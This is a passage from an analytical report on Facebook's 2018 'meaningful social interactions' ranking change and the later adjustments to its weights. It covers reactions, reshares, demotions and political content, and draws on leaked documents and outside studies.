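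The leaked accounts conflict on time spent. According to a November 2019 research note that Metz describes, MSI increased the time people spent looking at News Feed during 2018, along with revenue and daily use. Time in the feed can rise while time on the whole platform falls, so both accounts may be right, but neither article gives figures. Time on Facebook had also declined in 2017 (WBGO, 2018), so a simple comparison of the two years would attribute part of an older trend to MSI.

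Results varied by country. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing daily use among Android users in India and concluded that recommending more video could make up the loss. By the end of September they had identified 11 countries for a mix of MSI and video. Ethan Zuckerman of the University of Massachusetts at Amherst told Metz that people in some countries, such as Myanmar, use Facebook more as a news service than to keep up with friends. If so, a formula that favored friends over media was poorly suited to those countries from the start.

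The part of the revision that favored close friends seems to have worked. According to one memo, people found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, and the posts were also more trustworthy. But staff found that this benefit was smaller than the harm from the weight given to comments and reshares. Data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many said their feeds had become worse. Hagey and Horwitz give no percentages, and it is unclear whether the surveys included a comparison group. Still, this finding comes closer than any other internal one to testing Zuckerberg's public promise that time on Facebook would become more valuable.

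In the fall of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the new ranking "isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions". He cited a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on animals and self-care were having trouble finding an audience. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform".

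Peretti had an interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 percent in the first half of 2018. Other publishers had lost much more, including Breitbart, which lost 46 percent. But Facebook's data partly supported his complaint. In November 2018 an employee analyzed posts linking to BuzzFeed and found that those with more negative comments got more clicks on the link. The employee then checked 13 other popular publishers and domains and found that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. This shows that publishers could profit from angry comments, but not that this became possible only after January 2018.

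Political parties told Facebook that they had changed what they posted. In an internal report from April 2019, two researchers wrote that a Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80 percent negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. One said it tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

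The parties were describing their own behavior, and the 80 percent figure is one team's estimate. A party that has turned negative may also prefer to blame Facebook. But admitting to a negative campaign is somewhat embarrassing, and parties in very different countries gave similar accounts. Other numbers from the period are harder to interpret. Insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43 percent in 15 months, according to the security firm Constella Intelligence, but those months began with the clashes over Catalan independence in fall 2017, which could explain some of the increase.

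### News links and local parties in outside data

The internal evidence comes from Facebook's staff and from people with complaints about the company. Outside researchers have looked for effects of the 2018 change using data that do not depend on either group's opinion of it.

Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, studied how US users treated links to 1,231 popular news sites from January 2017 to December 2020. Facebook supplied monthly counts of views, clicks, likes, comments and shares, with noise added for privacy, and sorted users from very liberal to very conservative. The researchers gave each site a political score, based on which voters share its links on Twitter, and a quality score, based on expert ratings. They could then measure the ideological gap, which is the distance between the average site liberals click on and the average site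 conservatives click on.

Engagement with news fell steadily through 2017, then rose from the start of 2018 until early 2020. One might have expected the opposite from a revision meant to make room for friends and family. Engagement with links to other kinds of sites also turned upward, so the change was probably platform-wide.

The ideological gap had been narrowing, but it widened moderately around the time of the revision before resuming its gradual decline. The share of clicks to low-quality sites ranged between about 20 and 30 percent over the four years. It dropped suddenly in March 2018, when one set of these sites nearly vanished from the data. It then rebounded, mainly among conservative users, before falling slowly until 2020. If MSI caused these changes, its effect on what people read was fairly small and did not keep growing.

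Fraxanet and colleagues also found that users at both political extremes were more likely than moderates to like, comment on or react angrily to the news they saw. This is a plausible mechanism because a formula that weights comments heavily gives these users more influence over what everyone else sees. The pattern was weakest for shares, which suggests that the weight on comments may have favored extreme material more than the weight on reshares did.

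The gap widened much more sharply in 2020 than in 2018, even though Facebook reduced the weight on reshares early in 2020 and engagement fell. This complicates the claim that rewarding engagement drives people apart, because the gap should then have narrowed. The pandemic and a presidential election may explain the widening, and comments still had a high weight. But if outside events can explain 2020, they might also explain some of the change in 2018, when the US held midterm elections.

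Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, compared the pages of local Republican and Democratic parties across the United States. In an interview with Kissell (2022), in *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*, they gave the number of times that people shared the parties' posts:

| January to June | Republican posts | Democratic posts |
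|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 150,862 | 222,297 |
| 2019 | 1,684,586 | 800,659 |

Shares of Republican posts rose about elevenfold and shares of Democratic posts less than fourfold, even though the Democratic parties posted more often. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that the full data run from January 2016 to August 2021 and include Twitter, where Republicans saw no similar jump. That makes it less likely that local Republicans had simply become more popular online.

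The timing complicates any simple link to MSI. Democrats were ahead in the first half of 2018, when MSI was already in place, and a statistical model placed the break in the fall. Perhaps Facebook adjusted the formula again in the fall, or parties took months to learn what worked, or the midterm campaign energized Republicans on Facebook in particular. Reuning and colleagues conclude only that "it seems possible" that ranking changes were responsible.

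Leading Republicans believed the opposite at the time. Party leaders complained to Facebook in June 2018, and Brad Parscale, who had run Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, told Hagey and Horwitz that "healthy" was a cover word for limiting conservative and Trump videos. Parscale may have been right about those videos while local parties gained. But the disagreement is a reason for some caution about the Polish and Spanish parties' claims, since campaign staff see only their own results and have to guess at the cause.

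### A model of ranking and two surveys of voters

Germano and colleagues make the most ambitious case that the 2018 revision increased polarization. They use a mathematical model to show how it could have happened, then look for the effect in surveys. Germano and Gómez also worked on the study of news links, so the two papers are not fully independent.

In the model, people arrive one after another and choose from a ranked list of news items. Each item reports some value for an unknown fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine, and most items are near the truth. People can see which side an item is on but must click to learn how extreme it is. After reading it they may also "highlight" it, which stands for liking or sharing. The popularity $\kappa$ of item $m$ after person $n$ is

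$$\kappa_{n,m}=\kappa_{n-1,m}+\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } n \text{ does not click on } m\\ 1 & \text{if } n \text{ only clicks}\\ 1+\eta & \text{if } n \text{ clicks and highlights}\end{cases}$$

The most popular item goes to the top of the list, where more people click on it. Germano and colleagues treat MSI as an increase in $\eta$, the weight that the platform gives to highlights.

An item's expected popularity is roughly proportional to $1+\eta\mu$, where $\mu$ is the chance that a reader highlights it. Suppose 1 percent of readers highlight a moderate article and 4 percent highlight an extreme one. With $\eta=1$, the two articles are almost level, at 1.01 and 1.04. With $\eta=30$, they are at 1.3 and 2.2. The extreme article then ranks higher, so more people read it, and some of them highlight it too.

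Germano and colleagues prove that raising $\eta$ increases total engagement, the average distance between the truth and what people read, and the distance between what the two sides read. The result depends on people with extreme views being more likely to highlight. If everyone were equally likely to do so, a higher $\eta$ could make the ranking more accurate by pooling what many people know, as it may with restaurant reviews. The model therefore implies that rewarding interactions with the same weights can work well for recipes but cause harm in politics. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) also finds that rewarding engagement increases extremism, using a related model with some parameters taken from experiments on people.

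Germano and colleagues tested the prediction with a *difference-in-differences* design. It compares how much outcomes shifted in a group exposed to a change with how much they shifted in an unexposed group over the same period, so that trends common to both cancel out.

The Italian data cover 26,558 survey responses from June 2017 to June 2018. The exposed group was people who used the internet to form political opinions. Before the revision, 36 percent of respondents placed themselves outside the moderate range, which ran from center-left to center-right. Afterward, the share among internet users rose by 4.6 percentage points relative to everyone else, in the version of the analysis with the most controls. Their *affective polarization*, or warmth toward their own political side and hostility toward the other, rose by about 0.12 of a standard deviation. (The article's text puts this at 0.9,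 which does not match the figures in its table.)

The American data come from 11,234 responses to six Pew Research Center surveys between January 2016 and July 2019, and the comparison is between Facebook users and users of other social media. Before the revision, about 19 percent of respondents called themselves very liberal or very conservative. Afterward, that share rose among Facebook users relative to the other group. The estimated increase is 7.2 percentage points with the most controls and 4.4 to 5.1 points with fewer. The lowest estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

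Both comparisons have weaknesses. The Italian survey had no question about Facebook, so "the internet" serves as a proxy, although nearly 80 percent of Italian internet users were on Facebook. Italy also held a general election on March 4, 2018. The result holds without January through March, but in the remaining months anti-establishment parties were negotiating to form a government, and people who followed this online may have reacted differently from people who watched it on television. The American survey does identify Facebook users, but its six waves are irregular, which makes it difficult to check whether the groups were following the same trend before 2018. People also join and leave Facebook. If moderates left faster than others, the remaining users would look more extreme even if nobody had changed their mind.

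Experiments from 2020 found no such effect. During the three months around the US election, Guess and colleagues ran the test of chronological feeds described earlier and another that removed reshares from some Facebook users' feeds. Both changes altered what people saw, but neither measurably changed their political attitudes. Germano and colleagues answer that three months may be too short, and that a test on a small fraction of users misses the effects of changing a platform for everyone. The second objection is stronger, because the effect appears by the third month in their own Italian estimates.

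### Facebook's reply and the limits of the evidence

When the leaked documents became public in 2021, a Facebook spokesperson told Fox Business in a statement, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No" (*Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*). The company pointed to research showing that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. It also said that meaningful engagement with friends and family is better for people's well-being than the alternative.

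Political divisions predated MSI, so MSI did not create polarization. Facebook's staff had made a narrower complaint, that the formula rewarded outrage and that publishers and parties were responding to it. This could make posts angrier even in a country that was already divided. The evidence for this complaint is fairly good, because the incentive follows from the formula's weights, the company's own analysis found that negative comments correlated with clicks, and several people who wrote the posts said they had adapted. The evidence that voters became more extreme as a result is much weaker.

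More data of the same sort would not answer the question, because Facebook changed the feed for nearly everyone within a few weeks and outsiders have no group of similar users who kept the old formula. They can compare Facebook with Twitter, or internet users with newspaper readers, but these groups also differ in how they respond to elections and scandals. Outsiders also cannot separate the effects of MSI from those of unannounced ranking changes Facebook made in the same months.

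Facebook's A/B tests could measure how users responded to existing posts under a new formula, but not which posts people would write once the formula applied to everyone. When only a tenth of users get the new formula, publishers and parties still write for the other nine-tenths and have little reason to change. If MSI did push the Polish party's posts from 50 to 80 percent negative, no test before launch would have detected the shift.

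## Facebook adjusts the weights of its new objective, 2018 to 2021

By the end of 2018 Facebook's staff had evidence that MSI rewarded outrage. The company kept the metric, but over the next two years or so it cut the points for emoji reactions and reshares, stopped counting some comments, dropped one part of the score for certain topics, and began to demote posts that users considered harmful. Some of these changes reduced harm, but comments still had a very high weight in the last full set of weights to leak, from the first half of 2020.

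Most of the evidence comes from internal documents, as described by the reporters who read them. The fullest account of the weights is *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a Washington Post report by Merrill and Oremus (2021). The reporters could often learn why staff wanted a change, but rarely how large its effect was.

### Five likes for every emoji

Facebook introduced five emoji reactions in 2016: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". In 2017, when people were posting and talking to each other less, it began to count each reaction as five likes. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step, so it probably reflects a stronger impression than a like. It also tended to put very high weights on new features it wanted people to adopt. Publicly, it told the news site Mashable only that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

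One employee warned that favoring "controversial" posts could open "the door to more spam/abuse/clickbait inadvertently". A colleague replied, "It's possible."

The meaning of a reaction was also unclear. Zuckerberg once publicly told a user that people could use the angry face to express dislike, yet each angry face raised the score of similar posts. The formula also treated a "haha" on a serious post as a sign of a meaningful interaction, although people in Myanmar consider it insulting, according to a December 2019 note seen by Metz.

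Facebook first cut the weight of every emoji reaction in 2018, from five likes to four. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political misinformation, toxic political posts, low-quality news and false health claims, including anti-vaccine material. Nieman Lab (2021) cites an outside report from 2019 in which "angry" was the dominant reaction on many publishers' pages, and Fox News drew nearly twice as many angry reactions as any other publisher.

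Staff then proposed several repairs:

- In April 2019 Facebook set up a way to demote posts with a disproportionate share of angry reactions. The documents leave unclear where it used this and what the effects were.
- From July, a proposal circulated to count several emojis as one like or as nothing, since "wow" and "haha" were also more common on toxic posts and misinformation.
- Late in the year, another proposal would have kept "love" and "sad" at four likes because they were safer.

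The last two required managers to accept "the principle of different values for different reaction types". Staff thought this would raise "fewer policy concerns" than trying to detect toxic comments, which was also technically harder. But Facebook dropped the plan for a worldwide change at the last minute. An employee wrote afterward that "the voice of caution won out", meaning that the company had chosen not to distinguish between emotions. Later in 2019 staff again proposed a lower weight for "angry", and one suggested removing the button, but the weights stayed the same.

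Merrill and Oremus do not name the people who blocked the change. Some employees objected on principle. One called anger a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that posts that make people angry may be essential to protests against corrupt regimes. Political caution may also have played a part, since public policy staff usually reviewed significant changes to ranking, according to another leaked Facebook document. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan writes that Facebook's engineers generally wanted to stay neutral about content. Equal weights favor whichever posts attract the most emojis, even though they look neutral, and the company's own data showed that "angry" reactions went disproportionately to bad posts.

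The Post's headline gave some readers the wrong idea, as Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* complained, because "love" earned five points as well. In fact "love" gained far more from the boost. According to a 2020 document, users clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times, compared with 63 billion likes. At five points each, that is 55 billion points for "love" and about 2 billion for "angry". The angry face mattered because so many of its clicks landed on the posts that Facebook was trying to suppress. (Techdirt also has the 2018 cut applying to "angry" alone, whereas Merrill and Oremus report that all the emojis kept the same weight.)

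### Why demotions failed on the highest scores

While some staff argued about emojis, others relied on demotions to limit harmful posts. If Facebook's models flagged a post as bad, the system could cut its score in half. The average post scored a few hundred points, so losing half would push it far down most people's feeds.

In 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts scored as high as a billion. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working". A demotion that halved a score of a billion would leave 500 million, still far above any ordinary post. To bring such a post level with one scoring 300, Facebook would have had to divide its score by more than three million.

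The enormous scores presumably came from the extra terms and boosts in the full MSI formula, which can multiply one another. Facebook used a boost of 600 for live video, and three boosts of that size would multiply a score by 216 million. The basic formula could not have produced such scores, because it adds up probabilities, none above 1, each multiplied by a weight of at most 30.

In Narayanan's simulation, a 20 percent cut in the chance that a user would see a post reduced the post's reach tenfold. Facebook could have expected a similar effect from a working demotion, but it cut the post's score instead, and a post that is still at the top of the feed after the cut is as likely to be seen as before. The penalty therefore failed on the posts with the highest scores, which were also the ones likely to reach the most people.

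The fault was an oversight, so nobody seems to have resisted fixing it. A cap on scores, or a penalty that moved posts down a fixed number of places, would have prevented it. Merrill and Oremus do not report whether Facebook adopted either, or how many harmful posts had escaped demotion. Staff were still working on demotions afterward. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists a 2020 explainer on new ways to measure the overall effectiveness of demotions and a 2021 warning that some demotions were less accurate than they should be, partly because the system relied on web addresses.

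### Downstream MSI

Researchers at Facebook wrote that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares", according to Hagey and Horwitz. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", in which the viewer is neither a friend nor a follower of the person who first posted the item. The data scientist worried that harmful posts could go viral before Facebook caught them.

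Staff later focused on downstream MSI, the credit a post earned for what was expected to happen after a reshare. In outline, it adds something like this to the score:

$$D(u,i)=P(\text{reshare}\mid u,i)\times E[\text{MSI from later viewers}\mid \text{reshare}]$$

Suppose 2 percent of viewers would reshare a false health story, and each reshare would lead to 40 points' worth of comments and reactions among their friends. The term adds 0.02 × 40, or 0.80 points. That is more than the entire score of the family photo in the earlier example, and it goes to the story even in the feeds of people who would never comment on it themselves. (These figures are invented.)

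In early tests, false content spread less when Facebook reduced this term for health posts and "civic" posts, the company's word for those about politics and public affairs. Facebook made the change in the spring of 2020. Hagey and Horwitz give no figures for its effect.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other kinds of posts. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she told colleagues in an April 2020 memo. She wrote that he was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

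This is one employee's summary of a meeting, though she wrote it at the time for people who had to act on it. If it is accurate, Zuckerberg was judging a repair to MSI by its effect on MSI. The removed term was a prediction of MSI, so removing it was likely to lower MSI whether or not users were worse off. MSI had also become less useful to the business. Metz reports that in early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that optimizing for it "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions", or visits to the app.

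Restricting the change to two topics also created a gap. The system could remove downstream MSI only from posts that its classifiers recognized as civic or health-related, and the civic classifier missed many such posts in what Facebook called "At-Risk Countries", where staff feared that online rumors could contribute to violence. An internal note, Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, describes a plan to test measures that don't depend on recognizing the topic. For a month, three groups of users in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States would each get one of these changes:

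1. a limit on how fast a post could travel down a chain of reshares;
2. a demotion for posts at least two reshares away from the original;
3. the removal of downstream MSI from all posts.

Another 1 percent of users would serve as a control group. Staff planned to measure inflammatory content and misinformation, along with MSI and sessions.

According to the note, such changes are easier to defend because they alter how posts go viral without requiring Facebook to judge individual posts. Staff had already found the second change effective against inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, but they intended all three for crises. Outside crises, a false story on a topic other than politics or health could still earn points because it was expected to start arguments among strangers.

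### Reshares lose their points while comments keep theirs

Facebook also cut the weight on reshares themselves. In 2018, a reshare with a substantial message was worth 30 points, the same as a "significant" comment. Narayanan writes that by the first half of 2020, the company had reduced the weight on reshares to 1.5, while the weight on comments remained high.

He suspects that this backfired. Ranking is a competition, so taking points away from one action helps the posts that do well on the others. Suppose two posts differ only in the following predictions, and a comment is still worth 30 points:

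| | P(reshare) | P(comment) | Score, reshare weight 30 | Score, reshare weight 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about a local scam | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.20 | 0.35 |
| Post that starts a quarrel | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The scam warning ranks first under the old weight but well behind under the new one. A publisher who noticed the change would write posts that draw comments, and divisive posts reliably do. Narayanan quotes a former social media producer who said Fox News deliberately posted material that would be "divisive and elicit a lot of comments".

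The mechanism is sound, but it is unclear how much effect it had. The same cut also reduced the reach of false stories that spread mainly through reshares, so the net result depends on how many harmful posts were of each kind. Narayanan acknowledges that nobody outside Facebook can know this without further leaks. Fraxanet and colleagues found that the ideological gap they measured widened sharply in 2020, which is consistent with his suspicion, but the pandemic and the election could also explain it.

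### "Angry" goes to zero

In 2020 Facebook changed the weights of the emoji reactions again, after new research found that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. This was a stronger argument inside the company than misinformation had been, perhaps because MSI was supposed to encourage those users to post. Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction to 1.5 likes. In September it cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes.

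Metz found a July 2020 proposal that showed how staff had chosen the weight. They had discussed with the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". An internal post on September 15 announced that the new weights would take effect around October 1.

The same overhaul changed what counted as a comment. Until then, a single-character comment, such as a period, had earned a post as many points as 15 likes, and people who wanted a post to spread could get others to leave them. Facebook stopped counting these comments and any that had since been deleted. Documents listed by Cameron and colleagues include a further plan to leave "engagement-bait", bullying and excessive comments out of the MSI metric, and a discussion of whether sticker comments deserved fewer points. The reporters describe no measured effect from the comment changes and no resistance to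 them.

Facebook hesitated for at least a year before it cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. Its data scientists then found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less "graphic violence". According to one document, users' level of activity on Facebook was unaffected.

This is the clearest success among the patches, and it had the smallest downside. The lack of a downside is unsurprising in hindsight, since users clicked "angry" less than 1 percent as often as "like". Merrill and Oremus do not say how large the reductions were, or whether the data scientists ran an A/B test or compared the weeks before and after. If they compared weeks, the US election that fall would make the result harder to interpret. "Love" and "sad" also gained points at about the same time, which could account for part of the improvement.

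The change did much less about arguments in the comments. Take the family photo and the divisive post from the earlier example, with the same invented predictions and 30 points for a comment:

| Weights of emoji reactions | Family photo | Divisive post |
|---|---|---|
| All 5 (early 2018) | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| All 4 (later in 2018) | 0.58 | 1.11 |
| All 1.5 (2020) | 0.53 | 1.01 |
| "Love" 2, "angry" 0 (from September 2020) | 0.54 | 0.95 |

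The first two cuts barely change the divisive post's lead, which stays at about 90 percent, because they lower "love" and "angry" together. Treating the two reactions differently shrinks the lead to 76 percent, but 0.90 of the divisive post's 0.95 points now come from comments. The photo would win only if Facebook cut the weight of a comment below 9.5 points. Even at 15 points, the weight once given to a comment consisting of a single period, the divisive post would lead by 0.50 to 0.39.

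### Posts that are "bad for the world"

Changing the weights could not help Facebook determine whether a comment was kind or a reshared story was true. Facebook also tried asking people directly about the posts they had seen. In November 2020, staff shared the findings of several such experiments, known as "P(Bad for the World)", which are described in the New York Times report *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020).

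The company had asked users in surveys whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad, which alarmed some employees. The team trained a model to predict these ratings and demoted posts with a predicted rating of "bad".

In early tests, the model reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people also opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", according to the internal summary. The team then tried a second version that demoted more posts, but less strongly. Facebook approved this version, which left more of the objectionable material in people's feeds but did not reduce their visits or their time on the site.

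Roose and colleagues do not give the size of either effect, so how much protection users lost is unknown. A Facebook spokesman told them that the company never changes News Feed *solely* because of the effect on time spent. His statement is compatible with the summary, which gives no reason for trying again except the drop in sessions.

Facebook may also have given up the stronger version too early. In the experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook's penalties for clickbait lowered activity at first but raised it in the long run. The "bad for the world" model might have done the same, and an early test could not have shown it. But people may enjoy many of the posts they call bad for the world, in which case the drop in activity could have been permanent.

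Narayanan also notes that even here, Facebook never set out its own view of what is good for the world and instead relied on what users said in a survey. That helped the company stay neutral, but it also meant that a false story would probably pass if most readers believed and approved of it.

Policy executives limited some other proposals. One was a model that demoted "hate bait", posts that stay within Facebook's rules but provoke many hateful comments, a problem the emoji cuts had missed. Two people familiar with the discussions told Roose and colleagues that Facebook confined the model to groups after policy staff determined that applying it to pages would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, disputed this. He argued that the model could punish publishers for what their followers wrote, and that hostile users could get a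 page demoted by filling it with toxic comments. Any penalty based on comments carries the second risk, because a publisher's opponents can post the comments that trigger it.

Facebook was bolder for a few weeks after the 2020 presidential election, when false claims of fraud were going viral. Zuckerberg agreed to increase the weight of "news ecosystem quality", a secret score for the quality of publishers' journalism that usually had a minor effect on ranking. Employees said that CNN, NPR and The New York Times became much more visible, while the partisan sites Breitbart, on the right, and Occupy Democrats, on the left, became less visible. Some staff asked to keep the "nicer news feed", but Rosen told reporters that the company had never planned to make the changes permanent.

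### Live video, up to 600 times

The last of these patches followed the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. To encourage people to stream live video, Facebook had weighted it up to 600 times more heavily than photos and text. According to an internal document, this weighting partly caused "ultra-rapid virality for several low quality viral videos".

Live video had played a big role in the riot, and immediately afterward Facebook capped the weight at 60. The cap was one of several "Break the Glass" emergency measures, which revived safety efforts the company had earlier undone. Merrill and Oremus report no measurement of the cap's effect, and Facebook did not answer their questions about live video.

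Sixty is still a large weight. If it multiplied a post's whole score, a live video that would otherwise score 300 points could reach 18,000, compared with 180,000 before the cap. A demotion that halved the score would still leave 9,000 points, far more than the few hundred of an average post.

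## Facebook turns down politics and news, 2021 to 2025

After the Capitol riot, Facebook decided to show people less politics. On January 27, 2021, Zuckerberg told investors that, according to user feedback, "people don't want politics and fighting to take over their experience" (quoted in Social Media Today).

In 2021 Facebook stopped ranking political and health posts higher for the comments and shares it expected them to attract, and gave more weight to what users said was worth their time. Late that year it also began pushing all posts on "sensitive" topics as far down the feed as it could. It gave up this blanket demotion by mid-2022 but kept the earlier ranking change, and in January 2025 it dropped the whole policy of showing less politics. Most of the inside account comes from documents that the Wall Street Journal described in January 2023. Election Law Blog and Techdirt's *Incredibly,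 Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale* reproduce long passages of the Journal's report.

### Replacing comments with "worth your time"

In *Political Content in Feeds*, Stepanov and Gupta (2021) announced the first tests on February 10, for a small percentage of users in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, with the United States to follow. The tests exempted posts from government agencies and COVID-19 information from health authorities. (Stepanov was the manager who had asked Zuckerberg a year earlier to remove downstream MSI from more kinds of posts.) At the end of August, they wrote that some tests now put "less emphasis" on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts, and more on how likely they were to give negative feedback.

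This understated the change. According to the passages in Techdirt, an internal document said "We take away all weight by which we uprank a post" based on predicted comments and shares. In the running example, if Facebook classified the divisive post as political, the post would lose its comment points and its score would fall from 0.95 to 0.05.

Staff called the change "defensible", for much the same reasons as the earlier plans to slow reshares. But unlike a limit on all reshares, it required Facebook to identify political posts. Stepanov and Gupta reported that by April 2023, Facebook was looking at the comments under a post to help decide whether it was political.

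Before the change, Facebook could already use its "worth your time" surveys in ranking, as Meta's *What Do People Actually See on Facebook in the US?* (2020) mentions. The change gave the predicted survey answers more weight for political posts.

A small fraction of users leave a large share of all comments, whereas a survey usually goes to a random sample, so the most vocal users don't dominate it. But platforms' predictions of survey answers can be weak. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation. Several platforms also found that the same model worked better on some subjects than on others, such as cats and politics. Predictions this weak can still improve a feed on average, but they will often be wrong about a particular post.

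Facebook had a reasonable case for treating politics separately. Participants in the same workshop said that the conflict between engagement and quality was stronger for political and health posts, and two other platforms had also changed how they ranked posts on those subjects.

In May 2022 Stepanov and Gupta reported, without giving figures, that people in the tests said they saw less content they did not find valuable. Techdirt, summarizing the Journal, adds that the change reduced use of Facebook and that the company accepted the decline. In 2020, by contrast, Facebook had weakened its "bad for the world" model when people opened the app less often. Facebook applied the new political weights worldwide in July 2022.

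### Demoting a whole subject

By late 2021 Zuckerberg and Meta's board were tired of accusations of bias and censorship, according to people who spoke to the Journal. Staff offered them a range of options, and they chose the most drastic, which was to demote posts on sensitive topics as much as possible.

The two measures affect political posts differently. Suppose Facebook can show users either the divisive post or an explainer about a local ballot measure. The explainer gets more likes, fewer comments, and better answers when Facebook asks users whether it was worth their time. All figures are invented except the comment weight of 30.

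| | Score with comments | Comments replaced by survey answers | Blanket demotion to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 | 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 | 0.040 |
| Divisive post | 0.05 + 0.90 = 0.95 | 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 | 0.095 |

Changing the signal puts the explainer ahead. The blanket demotion pushes both posts far below the family photo, at 0.54, and leaves the divisive post ahead of the explainer. It reduces the amount of politics people see without making the politics that remains any better. (In practice, the signal change reduces the amount as well, because most political posts lose points and other posts do not.)

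An internal presentation had warned of a similar problem. It said that most users wanted at least as much civic content as they were getting, and that their main bad experiences were with divisiveness and misinformation. Demoting all civic content would therefore also demote posts that people wanted to see.

The company tested the blanket demotion in the United States and Canada, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs*. Election Law Blog reproduces the Journal's summary of what followed:

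- Views of what Facebook considered "high quality news publishers", such as Fox News and CNN, fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less.
- Users complained more about misinformation.
- Donations to charity through Facebook's fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022.
- Users did not like the change.

The Washington Examiner puts the losses of outlets such as CNN and Fox News at 40 to 60 percent. It also says engagement with less trustworthy outlets rose, but the Journal itself says only that the established publishers lost more.

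Techdirt offers a likely explanation for the first finding, that established outlets are often the ones covering sensitive topics. An outlet that reports mainly on government has most of its posts demoted, while a site that mixes politics with celebrity gossip and animal videos keeps much of its reach. The fall in donations is harder to explain. Perhaps people give after reading about wars and disasters, which a classifier might well label sensitive, but other factors could have reduced giving in those six months.

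The demotion did not repair Facebook's reputation either. The share of US users who thought Facebook had a negative effect on politics stayed at about 60 percent. An internal analysis concluded that heavy demotion would come at a "high and inefficient cost", and Zuckerberg ended the plan by the end of June 2022. Meta did not dispute these findings in the statement quoted by The Washington Times (2023). A spokeswoman said the company had tested various approaches and settled on changes that "reduce politics, while giving people the experiences they want".

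Meta estimated that political content fell from 6 percent of feed views around the 2020 election to under 3 percent, Social Media Today reports. Some of that decline would have happened anyway once the election was over.

### What 40 news outlets lost

The best outside evidence covers a longer period. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) draws on 5,243,302 posts that 40 national US news outlets published between January 2016 and February 2025, along with nearly 7.9 billion reactions to them. Its comparison group is 396,468 posts from 21 pages unrelated to news, including those of the NFL, Netflix, Walmart and Chipotle.

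Facebook's announced dates do not reliably show when a change took effect, so the researchers first used a statistical method, which found 11 points where reactions to news shifted. They then estimated how many reactions a typical outlet's post received in each period between those points, so that a few huge outlets would not determine the result.

From the period that began in April 2020 to the one that began in mid-2023, reactions per news post fell by 78 percent. Reactions to the other pages rose by 78 percent. The researchers combined the two figures in a difference-in-differences comparison, the method that Germano and colleagues applied to voters, here using ratios:

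$$\frac{\text{news after}/\text{news before}}{\text{other pages after}/\text{other pages before}}=\frac{517/2395}{7879/4438}\approx\frac{0.22}{1.78}\approx 0.12$$

News posts received about 12 percent of the reactions they would have received if they had followed the same trend as other pages, such as those of restaurants and sports leagues. A general decline in reactions to Facebook pages would not explain this gap, because those other pages would have lost reactions too.

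The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without Facebook's changes. Talaga and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' trends before 2021, which supports the assumption. They also checked other explanations and found that the outlets did not post less, Facebook's US audience did not shrink, and visits to a subset of the outlets' own websites stayed fairly stable.

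Even so, 0.12 probably exaggerates the effect. The starting period included the pandemic and a presidential election, when people react to news unusually often. Measured from the two years before that period, the fall is about 66 percent. The comparison pages also competed with news for space in the same feeds. When Facebook moved a news post down, another post moved up, and that would sometimes have been a post from a comparison page, such as a football clip. The policy may therefore have caused part of the comparison group's gain, which would make the gap between the groups larger than the loss to news.

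The decline was also gradual. It began around the first tests in early 2021, but only two drops were statistically clear. The drop in spring 2022 came while Facebook was still pursuing the blanket demotion and shortly before it expanded the signal change. Reactions did not recover when Zuckerberg ended the blanket demotion that June, so the demotion cannot explain the whole decline.

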